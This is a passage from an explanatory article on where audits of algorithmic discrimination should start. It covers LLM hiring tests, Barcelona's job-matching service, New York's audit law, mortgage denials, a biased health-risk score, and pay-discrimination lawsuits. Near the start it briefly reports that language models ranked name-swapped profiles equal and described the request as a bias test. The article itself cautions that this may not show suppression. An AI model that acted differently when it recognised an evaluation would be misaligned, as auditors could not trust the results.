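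The order of the list had an effect at least as large as any of these. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between demographic groups in the ranking tests was 0.049 standard deviations. The data aren't sufficient to show that the position effect is larger, but an auditor who always lists the white candidate first could easily mistake it for an effect of race.

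When the four profiles differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time and, when asked about the purpose of the request, usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show whether a model was suppressing a preference or just treating identical applications as identical. To get usable rankings, the researchers had to mix strong and weak profiles and rotate the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position in the list.

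They also made a mistake in a side test with reworded instructions. The schedule assigned Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white names. As a result, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower in the side test. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications. Swapping names protects an auditor from omitted-variable bias only if every group's names appear on the same applications.

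The null results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that Qwen3.5-397B, a model in both studies, favoured Black names by about one point in yes-or-no decisions. The difference may come from the profiles. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the application is close to the model's cut-off, and a set of twelve profiles may contain few such cases. Gao and colleagues' 6,006 advertisements probably produced many more.

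Both studies find small direct effects in most recent models, but an employer shouldn't take much comfort from another employer's audit. A result applies only to the model, instructions and form of question the auditor tested, to files like the ones in the test, and to people whose files the model receives.

### Seven stages at Barcelona's employment service

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, runs a service that finds candidates for employers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 records pairing a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. The process has seven stages:

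1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a recruitment platform that belongs to an outside company.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews these profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and decides whom to hire.

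Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas.ai, a firm that does audits of this kind, and the article applies the firm's own method. The article recommends continuous monitoring with help from independent evaluators, a service such firms could sell. The work was part of an EU-funded research project, and the agency cooperated with it.

The result for women depends heavily on where the comparison begins:

| Start of the audit | Comparison | Women | Men | Ratio |
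|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Share of people registered | 51.5% | 48.5% | |
| | Share of people hired | 49.8% | 50.2% | 0.93 |
| Search results | Shortlisting rate, mid-salary jobs | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| | Shortlisting rate, full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| | Shortlisting rate, part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Shortlist | Employers' choices | No systematic records | | |

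If the audit starts at registration, the service looks fair. Judging by the two sets of shares, women's chance of being hired was about 93% of men's, and the difference isn't statistically significant. If the audit starts at the search results, it finds that analysts shortlisted women for mid-salary jobs (€15,000 to €24,000) at less than 0.8 times the men's rate. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of *adverse impact*, though European law has no such threshold. There was no gap for jobs below €15,000, and the ratio was 0.829 for jobs above €24,000.

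Some sectors had much larger gaps. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of people in the search results but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Women's share also fell significantly in three other sectors, rose in healthcare, and did not change significantly in the remaining fifteen.

An audit that starts at the shortlist could report almost nothing, because the agency doesn't systematically collect data on what employers do next. This also casts doubt on the near parity in hiring, which depends on the same incomplete records. If the parity is real, employers may have hired a larger share of the women on their shortlists than of the men. That could happen without favouritism if women needed stronger profiles to get shortlisted.

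These ratios don't measure causal effects. The dataset has no information on qualifications, skills or work experience, so nobody can tell whether an analyst would have shortlisted the same woman if her profile had said she was a man. Men in the search results for mid-salary jobs may have had more relevant experience, or analysts may have preferred men. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that the data can't separate the contributions of the candidates, the platform and the analysts. Gender is also missing from 24% of the records.

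The article claims that candidates' preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts, not candidates, do the matching. This seems too strong, since candidates may have told the agency what hours they wanted, and an analyst could reasonably take that into account.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also narrowed, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for everyone fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, which by itself would shrink a gap measured in points. But the ratio between the two rates also seems to have improved, from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9, so falling rates can't be the whole explanation. An auditor who pooled all five years would not be describing the service as it was at the end of the period.

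### The people missing from the search results

No candidates aged 55 and over appear in the Barcelona data as registered, shortlisted or hired, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An audit that compared selection rates between the age groups in the data would miss this. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the records with an official labour force survey, which in effect moves the audit's starting point to before registration.

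Older people may be missing because they didn't register, because the searches or the employers' requirements excluded them, or because someone removed them when preparing the dataset. Their complete absence from nearly half a million records looks more like the result of a rule than of many separate decisions by analysts. But the rule could have been a data-cleaning step that harmed nobody or an age limit that shut older people out of the service, and the records don't show which.

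Similarly, TalentClue returns only the profiles that match a search, and nobody records the rest. The agency also doesn't record which keywords and filters its analysts use, and the filters include sex and age. If an analyst searched only for men, the results would contain no women, and an audit of the shortlisting that followed would have no women to compare.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men in the database are equally suitable for a set of jobs. The searches return 300 of the women and 500 of the men, and analysts then shortlist 10% of each group, or 30 women and 50 men. The ratio of the women's shortlisting rate to the men's would be 1 in an audit that starts at the search results, but 0.6 in one that starts at registration. Without a record of the 700 women and 500 men whom the searches left out, an auditor couldn't tell that the searches caused the disparity.

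Barcelona's records show a possible problem at this stage. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for those matched to men, and the average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors. The gap could come from the search terms, the platform's matching, or differences in experience that the data don't include.

Missing records were also the main obstacle in the research on police stops, but here they would be much easier to collect, because the people a search leaves out are already in the database. The agency would need to save each query, its filters, its results, and a copy of the database at the time of the search. An auditor could then calculate how often each group's eligible profiles appeared in the results. With access to the platform, the auditor could also change the sex recorded in the profiles and rerun the same searches, to estimate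 the causal effect of recorded sex itself on which profiles appear.

At present, Barcelona Activa couldn't do this even if it kept such records. TalentClue's owner keeps the details of the matching method confidential, even from the agency and the auditors, and gave them no results from its own fairness tests. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public bodies require access to this information before they buy a system.

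### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, is one of the few laws that specify what an audit of hiring software must measure. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

The law covers a tool only if it plays a large part in the decision. According to AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), an unofficial copy of the city's rules, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and then:

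Impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor has to do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age. In one example in the Rules of the City of New York, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but has to explain why and report the group's numbers.

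The law doesn't require employers to act on the results, however bad they are, but employers must still obey other laws against discrimination.

The required audit starts when someone applies for a specific job, or when an employer considers an employee for promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law doesn't apply to software that scans a bank of CVs, contacts potential candidates or invites applications. A search of registered profiles like Barcelona's would probably not need an audit in New York, because the people in the database haven't applied for the job in question, though Galdón-Clavell argues that Barcelona's system would have passed one.

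The starting point can also be unclear when an employer filters applications before the tool scores them. The rules suggest dividing the number of people selected by the number who applied. But they also require the auditor to use data from the tool's use in assessing candidates, which may not include people rejected by an earlier filter. In the company example, the choice of starting point makes a large difference to the impact ratio. The table gives this ratio for the less successful group, first with a ranking model that does not receive the group marker and then with the variant that is harsher on group B's middling candidates.

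| | Only people the ranking model scored | All 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking model ignores group | 0.90 (group A) | 0.83 (group B) |
| Ranking model biased against group B | 0.98 (group B) | 0.73 (group B) |

The biased ranking model has the ratio closest to 1 because the filter lets through a stronger mix of Bs, which almost exactly hides the model's bias against them. An auditor who swapped the markers on the same files would find the bias immediately.

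An impact ratio therefore can't replace a correspondence experiment as a test for disparate treatment. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 accepted about 92% of candidates with white names and 90% of identical candidates with Black names. The impact ratio is 0.98, which would be unlikely to raise concern, even though the model was responding to race. Conversely, a tool that ignores race can have a low ratio because of differences between the applicants. The city's requirements are only a minimum, so an auditor could report both measures.

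Pooling data across employers can also hide disparities. An employer can rely on an audit that combines data from many employers if it has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection doesn't require those employers to have been filling similar jobs. Suppose a tool selects 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20% and 40% for finance jobs. If all four groups of applicants are the same size, the pooled rates are both 40% and the impact ratio is 1, even though the ratio for the finance jobs alone is 0.5.

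Something like this seems to happen in practice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, all screened with software from one vendor, pymetrics. The software had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that the pattern disappeared in the overall averages. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, told Dunham that earlier research had averaged across all the positions a vendor screens for. The study's findings are based on impact ratios, which don't show how the software would have scored the same people if they had belonged to another group. Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit against another large vendor, may help settle who is liable for such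 results.

Compliance with the New York law has been patchy. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study of 391 employers in which 5% had posted an audit, and 96% of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Some of the other employers may not have had an audit to post, since employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. But employers with bad results have a reason to decide that it doesn't, so the published results are probably better than those of employers overall.

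The city may soon enforce the law more strictly. In December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a new data analysis division, the law firm WilmerHale reports in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but under the current rules those audits could still leave out everyone whom a CV database search passed over.

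## Mortgage denials and health-risk scores: disparities that arrive with the data

An audit can miss people whom a CV search passes over, because nobody recorded them, but people who do appear in the records may also be at a disadvantage because of what the records contain. Before a model makes a decision, data collection produces both the facts in each person's file, such as a mortgage applicant's income and debts, and the past cases that developers use to build the model. Those cases include the *label*, the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict.

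A manager who unfairly marks down one employee worsens that employee's file. If managers do this to a whole group and the company trains its ranking model on their ratings, the model may give low scores to anyone who resembles that group, including new employees those managers have never met.

### The gap in mortgage denials

US lenders must report the mortgage applications they receive and what they decide. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) uses these reports to study 89,465 applications for loans to buy homes in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of the 6,744 Black applicants and 9.5% of the 82,721 white applicants, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. On average, the Black applicants had lower incomes ($143,600 compared with $204,500), had slightly more debt relative to income, and wanted to borrow a larger share of the property's value.

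The study estimates how much of the gap would remain if the two groups had the same finances.

| Part of the gap | Percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect effect, through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| of which debt relative to income | 2.4 | |
| of which credit score | 1.6 | |
| of which income | 1.4 | |
| of which loan relative to property value | 0.7 | |
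| Total | 7.9 | |

The total differs from the raw gap of 7.5 points, presumably because it adjusts for neighbourhood and comes from a random sample of 30,000 applications. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

If an audit starts when the lender first perceives an applicant's race, the applicant's finances are already fixed, so only the 1.9 points could be disparate treatment by the lender. The other 6.1 points may reflect discrimination by employers or other lenders, among many other causes, but they would remain even if the lender ignored race. Rajamanickam equates this indirect part with disparate impact. That seems hasty, since a lender has an obvious justification for considering debt.

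### The interventional direct effect

The 1.9 points are an *interventional direct effect*. With Y as 1 for a denial and 0 otherwise, the definition is:

Interventional direct effect = E[Y(b, G) − Y(w, G)]

G is a financial profile drawn at random from those of white applicants in similar neighbourhoods. A controlled direct effect is measured with everyone given the same chosen profile, so each profile has its own controlled effect. The interventional effect is the average of these effects, weighted by how common each profile is among white applicants.

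Unlike Pearl's natural direct effect, a direct effect defined by randomly assigned financial profiles doesn't depend on what finances each Black applicant would have had if white. *Causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventions* (Díaz and Hejazi, 2019) points out that even a randomised trial can't recover natural effects, so no experiment can disprove a claim about them. An experimenter could at least assign random financial profiles to test files.

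In a made-up example, applicants have either low or high debt:

| | Low debt | High debt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of white applicants | 80% | 20% | |
| Share of Black applicants | 60% | 40% | |
| Denial rate, white applicants | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| Denial rate, Black applicants | 6% | 35% | 17.6% |

If the applicants differ in nothing else that matters, the controlled direct effect is 1 point at low debt and 10 points at high debt. Weighted by white applicants' profiles, the direct effect averages 2.8 points, and the indirect effect is the remaining 5.8 points of the 8.6-point gap. Weighted by Black applicants' profiles, the direct effect is 4.6 points and the indirect effect is 4.0. The split depends on which group's profiles supply the weights, and the same ambiguity came up in dividing the foster-care gap between screeners and investigators.

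Rajamanickam reports only the estimate that uses white profiles. An auditor who wants to know how much race affected the Black applicants who actually applied would need the estimate that uses Black profiles, which could be larger or smaller than 1.9 points.

The two parts add up to the whole gap in this example. But *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) notes that interventional effects don't always add up to the ordinary total effect. Drawing profiles at random breaks the link between a person's finances and other things about that person that affect the outcome.

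### What the records leave out

Inherited wealth, which the dataset doesn't include, probably affects both an applicant's debts and the lender's decision. Rajamanickam acknowledges this and concludes that the natural effects can't be determined from the data, but argues that interventional effects avoid the problem because they allow unrecorded facts to influence both finances and denials.

This is a mistake. Both *Nonparametric causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventional (in)direct effects* (2020) and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) list the absence of such facts as an assumption needed to estimate interventional effects. The paper's own proof also depends on this assumption, because one step replaces the denial rate we would see if all Black applicants in a neighbourhood had a certain profile with the rate among those who actually have it. The two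 rates are equal only if applicants with that profile resemble the rest in every unrecorded way that affects denial.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that among applicants with the same recorded finances, 20% of the Black applicants and 10% of the white applicants have too little cash to complete the purchase. Lenders ignore race and deny 25% of those who are short of cash and 6% of the others. They would then deny 9.8% of the Black applicants and 7.9% of the white ones. The gap of 1.9 percentage points is the same as the estimated direct effect, but it comes entirely from the difference in cash.

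Missing information could also hide discrimination. If loan officers encouraged Black customers to apply only when their prospects were excellent, the Black applicants would be stronger than they look in the data, and the true direct effect would be larger. The study covers only applications that ended in a loan or a denial. If loan officers helped white applicants to complete a faulty application but let Black applicants give up, this unequal treatment would not show up in the results.

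The paper measures how sensitive its result is to missing facts with an *E-value*. If RR is the ratio of the two denial rates, the formula is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The direct effect corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2, which gives an E-value of 1.68. An unrecorded fact could explain the whole effect only if it were associated about that strongly with both race and denial, or less strongly with one and more strongly with the other. Being short of cash is strong enough in the example, because it is twice as common among Black applicants and makes denial about four times as likely.

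By the paper's guideline, a robust result has an E-value well above 2. The confidence interval also starts at only 0.1 points, and by the same formula, a missing fact with ratios of about 1.1 could reduce that lower bound to zero.

The credit scores are another problem. The data don't include them, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate on approved loans and the lender's stated reason for each denial. The inferred score depends partly on the decision it is used to explain. If a lender charged Black borrowers more because of their race, their inferred scores would be lower.

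The division of the 6.1 points among four financial facts is also doubtful, because a debt-to-income ratio depends on income. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, explain that when one mediator affects another, an extra path runs through both, and separating the paths requires further assumptions. The mortgage study instead multiplies regression coefficients for each fact and scales the results to add up to the total.

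Rajamanickam describes the 1.9 points as a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. The cash example shows that the true figure could be zero. The proof of the bound also omits the change that random profiles make to the second of the two terms in the direct effect, and includes only the change to the first. It is safer to treat the 1.9 points as the gap that remains after adjusting for a few recorded facts, one of which depends partly on the lenders' decisions.

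### Facts that lenders produce themselves

Lenders also decide how much to lend, for how long and at what interest rate. In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier research for treating these loan terms as facts about the borrower.

Suppose a bank charges women higher interest rates than equally reliable men, and some of the women default because of the higher payments. An auditor who adjusts for the interest rate will conclude that the rate explains the women's defaults. If the bank trains a model on past repayments, the model may rate women as worse risks because the bank's own pricing affected those repayments.

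Majumdar and colleagues measure two effects of sex on loan terms. One lets the borrower's finances change along with sex, and the other holds them fixed. They then estimate how often different terms would have changed whether the borrower repaid. The method assumes there are no hidden confounders, a weakness it shares with the mortgage study, but it does separate the bank's decisions from the borrower's finances.

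This distinction affects where an audit of a lender should start. If an applicant's debts include an expensive earlier loan from the same lender, an audit that takes those debts as given may miss the lender's own discrimination.

### A health score that never used race

In a well-known American case, the disparity came mainly from the label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The study used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

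The developers had left race out of the inputs. The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year. The reasons might include difficulty getting to appointments, less trust in doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

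The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, each to predict a different label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
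| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models excluded race and were trained the same way, so the differences come from the label. Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding the sickest ones.

The study's abstract reports a much larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which none of the new labels achieved. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally healthy.

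Doctors made the final choice for many patients, but they corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

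### Why changing the race field finds nothing

If an auditor had changed the race in every patient's record and run the score again, no score would have changed, because the formula doesn't use race as an input. An audit that starts at the score would therefore correctly find that race had zero effect, however badly the score served Black patients.

Starting the audit earlier could give a different result. Suppose some doctors ordered fewer tests for patients they perceived as Black. Hypothetically changing the doctors' perceptions would alter both the patients' files and the spending figures that the developers used as labels. To estimate the effect, the auditor would have to correct the records, retrain the scoring model on them, and compare each patient's old and new scores.

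This counterfactual is more complicated than changing one file, because each patient's score would depend on how doctors had perceived thousands of other patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues avoided these difficulties by comparing the health of Black and white patients who had the same risk score, so their result is closer to the unwarranted disparity in the child protection study than to a measure of disparate treatment.

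### How biased labels affect a model

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) worked out when swapping the indicators of a person's group will reveal a biased label. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated these scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by adding b points, on average, to the men's scores and subtracting b from the women's.

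Next, they trained models on numerical summaries of the application texts, known as embeddings. The models had no gender field, but the texts contained names, pronouns and other clues. In simplified form, the average difference between the male and female versions of the same application is:

Swap effect = baseline + 2b × (change in the predicted probability that the applicant is a man)

The baseline, which is the swap effect in a model trained on the unbiased scores, was −0.67 points, in women's favour. The researchers suspect omitted-variable bias, since the embeddings may have missed some relevant qualities that were more common among women. Changing the gender clues raised the predicted probability of being a man by 0.91, so nearly all the bias in the labels carried over into the model.

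When b is 1, the formula gives about 1.2 points in men's favour. But when b is about 0.37, the two biases cancel, so a correspondence experiment would find no effect even though the labels put men more than 0.7 points ahead of equally good women.

The researchers also tried removing the gender clues. As with blinded job applications, this makes the swap effect zero by design. But given one man's and one woman's redacted application, a model could still identify which was which about 81% of the time, so it could reproduce some of the labels' bias through the remaining differences. The health score had a similar weakness, because patients' claims can reflect unequal access to care without stating anyone's race.

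Their own solution has a language model rate each application on 396 criteria that admissions officers considered relevant, and bases predictions only on those ratings. The swap effect was close to zero. At every level of bias they tested, this method also produced the most gender-balanced and best-qualified group of admitted students. The comparison may favour the method, since admissions staff at the same programme helped develop the criteria and also gave the scores that were treated as the truth.

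A biased label can still distort how much each criterion counts. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If women do more of it and the labels are biased against women, the model may give public service too little weight. Changing a name would not reveal this, because the model would also score men with the same experience too low.

Leaving out inputs can help in other settings. As Isley and colleagues explain, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) showed that a model with a biased label can sometimes predict the true outcome better with fewer inputs. For instance, people who live far from a hospital may spend less on care without being healthier. A model that uses distance to predict spending would give them lower scores, and removing distance could make the scores a better guide to need.

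### Whether an audit should include the choice of label

When developers choose cost as a label, they don't perceive any particular patient's race, so an auditor has no perception to change. Unless they chose cost to exclude a group, the choice is a neutral rule, and the main question is whether it has a disparate impact. An audit for disparate treatment can start with a decision that produces labels, such as a manager's rating of an employee or a doctor's order for a test, because the manager and the doctor perceive the person they are deciding about.

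An audit of the organisation that chose the label should probably examine that choice too, even if it reports the result separately from disparate treatment. The label strongly affected who qualified for extra care, and the manufacturer was able to change it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* warns that such problems can remain invisible if ethical review begins only after developers have trained and validated a model. Cost would have passed a conventional check as a reliable measure of how much care people use.

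The auditor also has to know what the organisation wants to measure. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that predicted spending can help an insurer set prices or reserves and still be a poor basis for deciding who would benefit from more care. In a similar example from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a company defines good employees as those who are rarely late. If people from immigrant backgrounds tend to live further from work, this definition will put them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better.

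*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a statistical test for finished models. A model should predict its intended target better than it predicts something it was not meant to measure, such as a protected characteristic. If a model fails the test, its developers may need to reconsider what they are predicting, even if it passes a fairness evaluation. The test requires data on the intended target, which an auditor may not have.

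*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that organisations could measure with more effort, such as detailed health needs. Even a count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of those needs, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) mentions underdiagnosis as a source of bias in medical data. If doctors had missed more illness in Black patients, the count of conditions would also have understated their needs, though by less than cost did if few diagnoses were missing.

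A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan, so rejected applicants have no repayment label. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem in lending, bail and health care. A biased filter can therefore affect which past cases developers can use, as well as which new applicants the model scores.

### Counterfactual fairness

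In 2017, Kusner and colleagues proposed a standard called *counterfactual fairness*. A decision meets this standard if the person would have been equally likely to receive it had they belonged to another group and had everything that group membership affects, including their circumstances, changed as well.

Majumdar and colleagues describe the calculation in three steps. The analyst uses a causal model and the person's file to infer the background factors that made this person different from others. The analyst then changes the person's group while keeping those factors the same, and recalculates the file and the decision.

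Suppose a lender denies every applicant whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and a Black applicant's payments come to 42%. In the New York data, this percentage averages 2.9 points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants. If race caused that entire difference and affected everyone equally, this applicant's payments would have been 39.1% of income had the applicant been white, and the lender would have approved the loan. The lender's rule therefore fails the test, even though changing the race on the application would not change the decision.

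The assumption that race added exactly 2.9 points to this applicant's debt ratio is convenient but hard to defend, because nobody can observe what the applicant's finances would have been after a lifetime as a member of another group.

### Marking the paths that count

Counting every consequence of group membership may be too strict. With *path-specific fairness*, the auditor marks which paths from group to outcome are unacceptable, then measures or removes only the effects along those paths. Nabi and Shpitser developed this approach in 2018, and Chiappa extended it to counterfactuals for individuals in 2019.

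Suppose 1.0 of the applicant's extra 2.9 points comes from an overpriced earlier loan by the same lender, and the other 1.9 come from lower pay. If the auditor marks only the earlier loan as unacceptable, the corrected debt ratio is 41.0%, and the denial stands. If the auditor marks both paths, the ratio is 39.1%, and the lender should have approved the loan.

Plecko and Bareinboim offer a general template for such analyses. It separates a disparity into direct effects, indirect effects through mediators, and *spurious* effects, which arise because something else influences both group membership and the outcome. The template helps an analyst organise the assumptions, but someone still has to decide which effects are acceptable.

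People often disagree about this because they disagree about where bias enters. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that people who attribute a disparity to individuals' own behaviour tend to regard the data as unbiased, so they are satisfied if a model ignores group membership. People who attribute it to outside circumstances tend to think the same model passes on earlier discrimination. Lam associates these views with the political right and left respectively, which is a broad generalisation, but the first view fits naturally with a late starting point for an audit and the second with an early one.

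### Paths and starting points

Choosing a starting point is a simpler way to decide which paths count than marking them individually, because every path that leads from the change in perception counts. Marking paths lets the auditor count some consequences and exclude others that arise at the same time.

For example, a doctor might perceive a patient as Black, order a test for a disease that is more common among Black people, and cut the appointment short. The total effect from the moment of perception includes both decisions. An auditor who marks paths could accept the test and object only to the shorter appointment. Majumdar and colleagues similarly allow for the direct use of a patient's group in health care, where it can be beneficial.

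The extra freedom requires much more knowledge. If the paths begin with group membership, the auditor needs a model of how it affected a person's education, pay and debts, and has to assume that the model leaves out no important cause. The mortgage study shows how easily this can go wrong. An auditor who starts when a lender opens an application needs to change only the lender's perception of the applicant's group, and can do this experimentally if the lender uses software the auditor can run.

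An auditor can also combine the two approaches by choosing a starting point and then marking paths among the later stages. This keeps the causal model small, but it still leaves out anything that happened before the starting point.

In the New York data, an audit of the lenders' final decisions would count at most the direct part of the gap, which the study estimates at 1.9 points. An audit that counted every path would include all 7.9 points. Adding only the effects of a lender's own earlier loans would probably give a figure in between, but the auditor would need to know who made those loans and on what terms, which the data don't include.

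## Lawsuits: which earlier decisions a court counts

The share of the gap in mortgage denials attributed to the lender depends on which facts about an applicant the analyst takes as given. American courts have faced the same problem in pay cases since at least the 1980s, usually because one side's expert adjusts for something the employer decided. Lawyers call that factor a *tainted variable* if the employer's decision was discriminatory.

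### Rank, ratings and pay

Suppose a university employs 100 male and 100 female professors. It pays every full professor $120,000 and every associate professor $90,000. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women are full professors, and the rest are associate professors. The men therefore average $108,000 and the women $102,000, but the $6,000 gap disappears if an expert adjusts for rank.

If the promotion committee held women to a higher standard, adjusting salaries for rank hides that bias. If women hold lower ranks only because they joined more recently, an expert who ignores rank will blame the university for a difference it didn't cause. An expert who adjusts for rank starts the audit when the university sets salaries, while one who doesn't starts it at promotion or earlier.

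Courts have no fixed rule on whether a pay analysis may adjust for rank. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989), a federal appeals court held that the answer depends on whether discrimination has tainted rank at the particular institution. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that it had, so the university could keep rank in its analysis. The obvious way to look for taint is to analyse promotions separately, though in a small department even serious bias may not produce a statistically significant result. When plaintiffs allege discrimination in both rank and pay, as women on the faculty did in *Craik v. Minnesota State University Board*, an expert who adjusts pay for rank is assuming that the university is right about rank.

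Performance ratings are harder, because they may be biased and still be the only record of something that ought to affect pay. Virginia Commonwealth University found in 1989 that its female professors earned $1,354 less than comparable men, and in 1991 that the gap was $1,982. It raised women's pay, and male professors sued. The university had always based raises on merit, with department chairs judging each professor's teaching, research and service, but its study left those judgements out. The university argued that they were unsuitable for statistical analysis, while the men's expert called the study invalid without them, according to summaries of later rulings on the legal research site Go Syfert. In 1996 an appeals court sent the men's case to trial on the ground that a regression must include all the major factors. But the chairs who judged performance also recommended the raises, so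 a biased chair could have affected both.

In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a regression can be good evidence without including every measurable factor. Under a rule that later courts take from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), a party who attacks a regression for omitting a factor must show that including it would weaken the evidence of a disparity. A party who wants a factor excluded must, roughly, show that it is tainted by discrimination.

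Bazemore also concerned how far back a court may look. North Carolina's agricultural extension service had openly paid Black employees less before 1965, when the law didn't yet forbid it, and part of the gap remained afterwards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Petitioners* (1985) argued that Black employees could win by showing that the old policy still made their pay lower than that of white colleagues in the same jobs. The Court agreed that each unequal pay cheque was a new violation. An expert who adjusted for starting salary would have treated the effect of the old policy as a characteristic of the employees.

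### Harvard's personal rating

In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard, the two sides' experts disagreed about the *personal rating*, a score that Harvard's admissions officers gave applicants for qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership. Officers usually assigned it from the file, without meeting the applicant. On average, Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings than white applicants but higher academic ratings.

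The plaintiffs' expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, left the personal rating out of his preferred model because he thought race had influenced it. Harvard's expert, the economist David Card, kept it in because he thought it captured information from essays and recommendations that was missing from the other variables.

| Model | Personal rating | Estimated effect of being Asian American rather than white |
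|---|---|---|
| Arcidiacono's preferred model | Left out | About 1 percentage point less likely to be admitted |
| The same model with the rating added | Kept in | More than half of that penalty remains |
| Card's preferred model | Kept in | Less than 0.1 points, not statistically significant |
| The same model without the rating | Left out | About a third of a point less likely, statistically significant |

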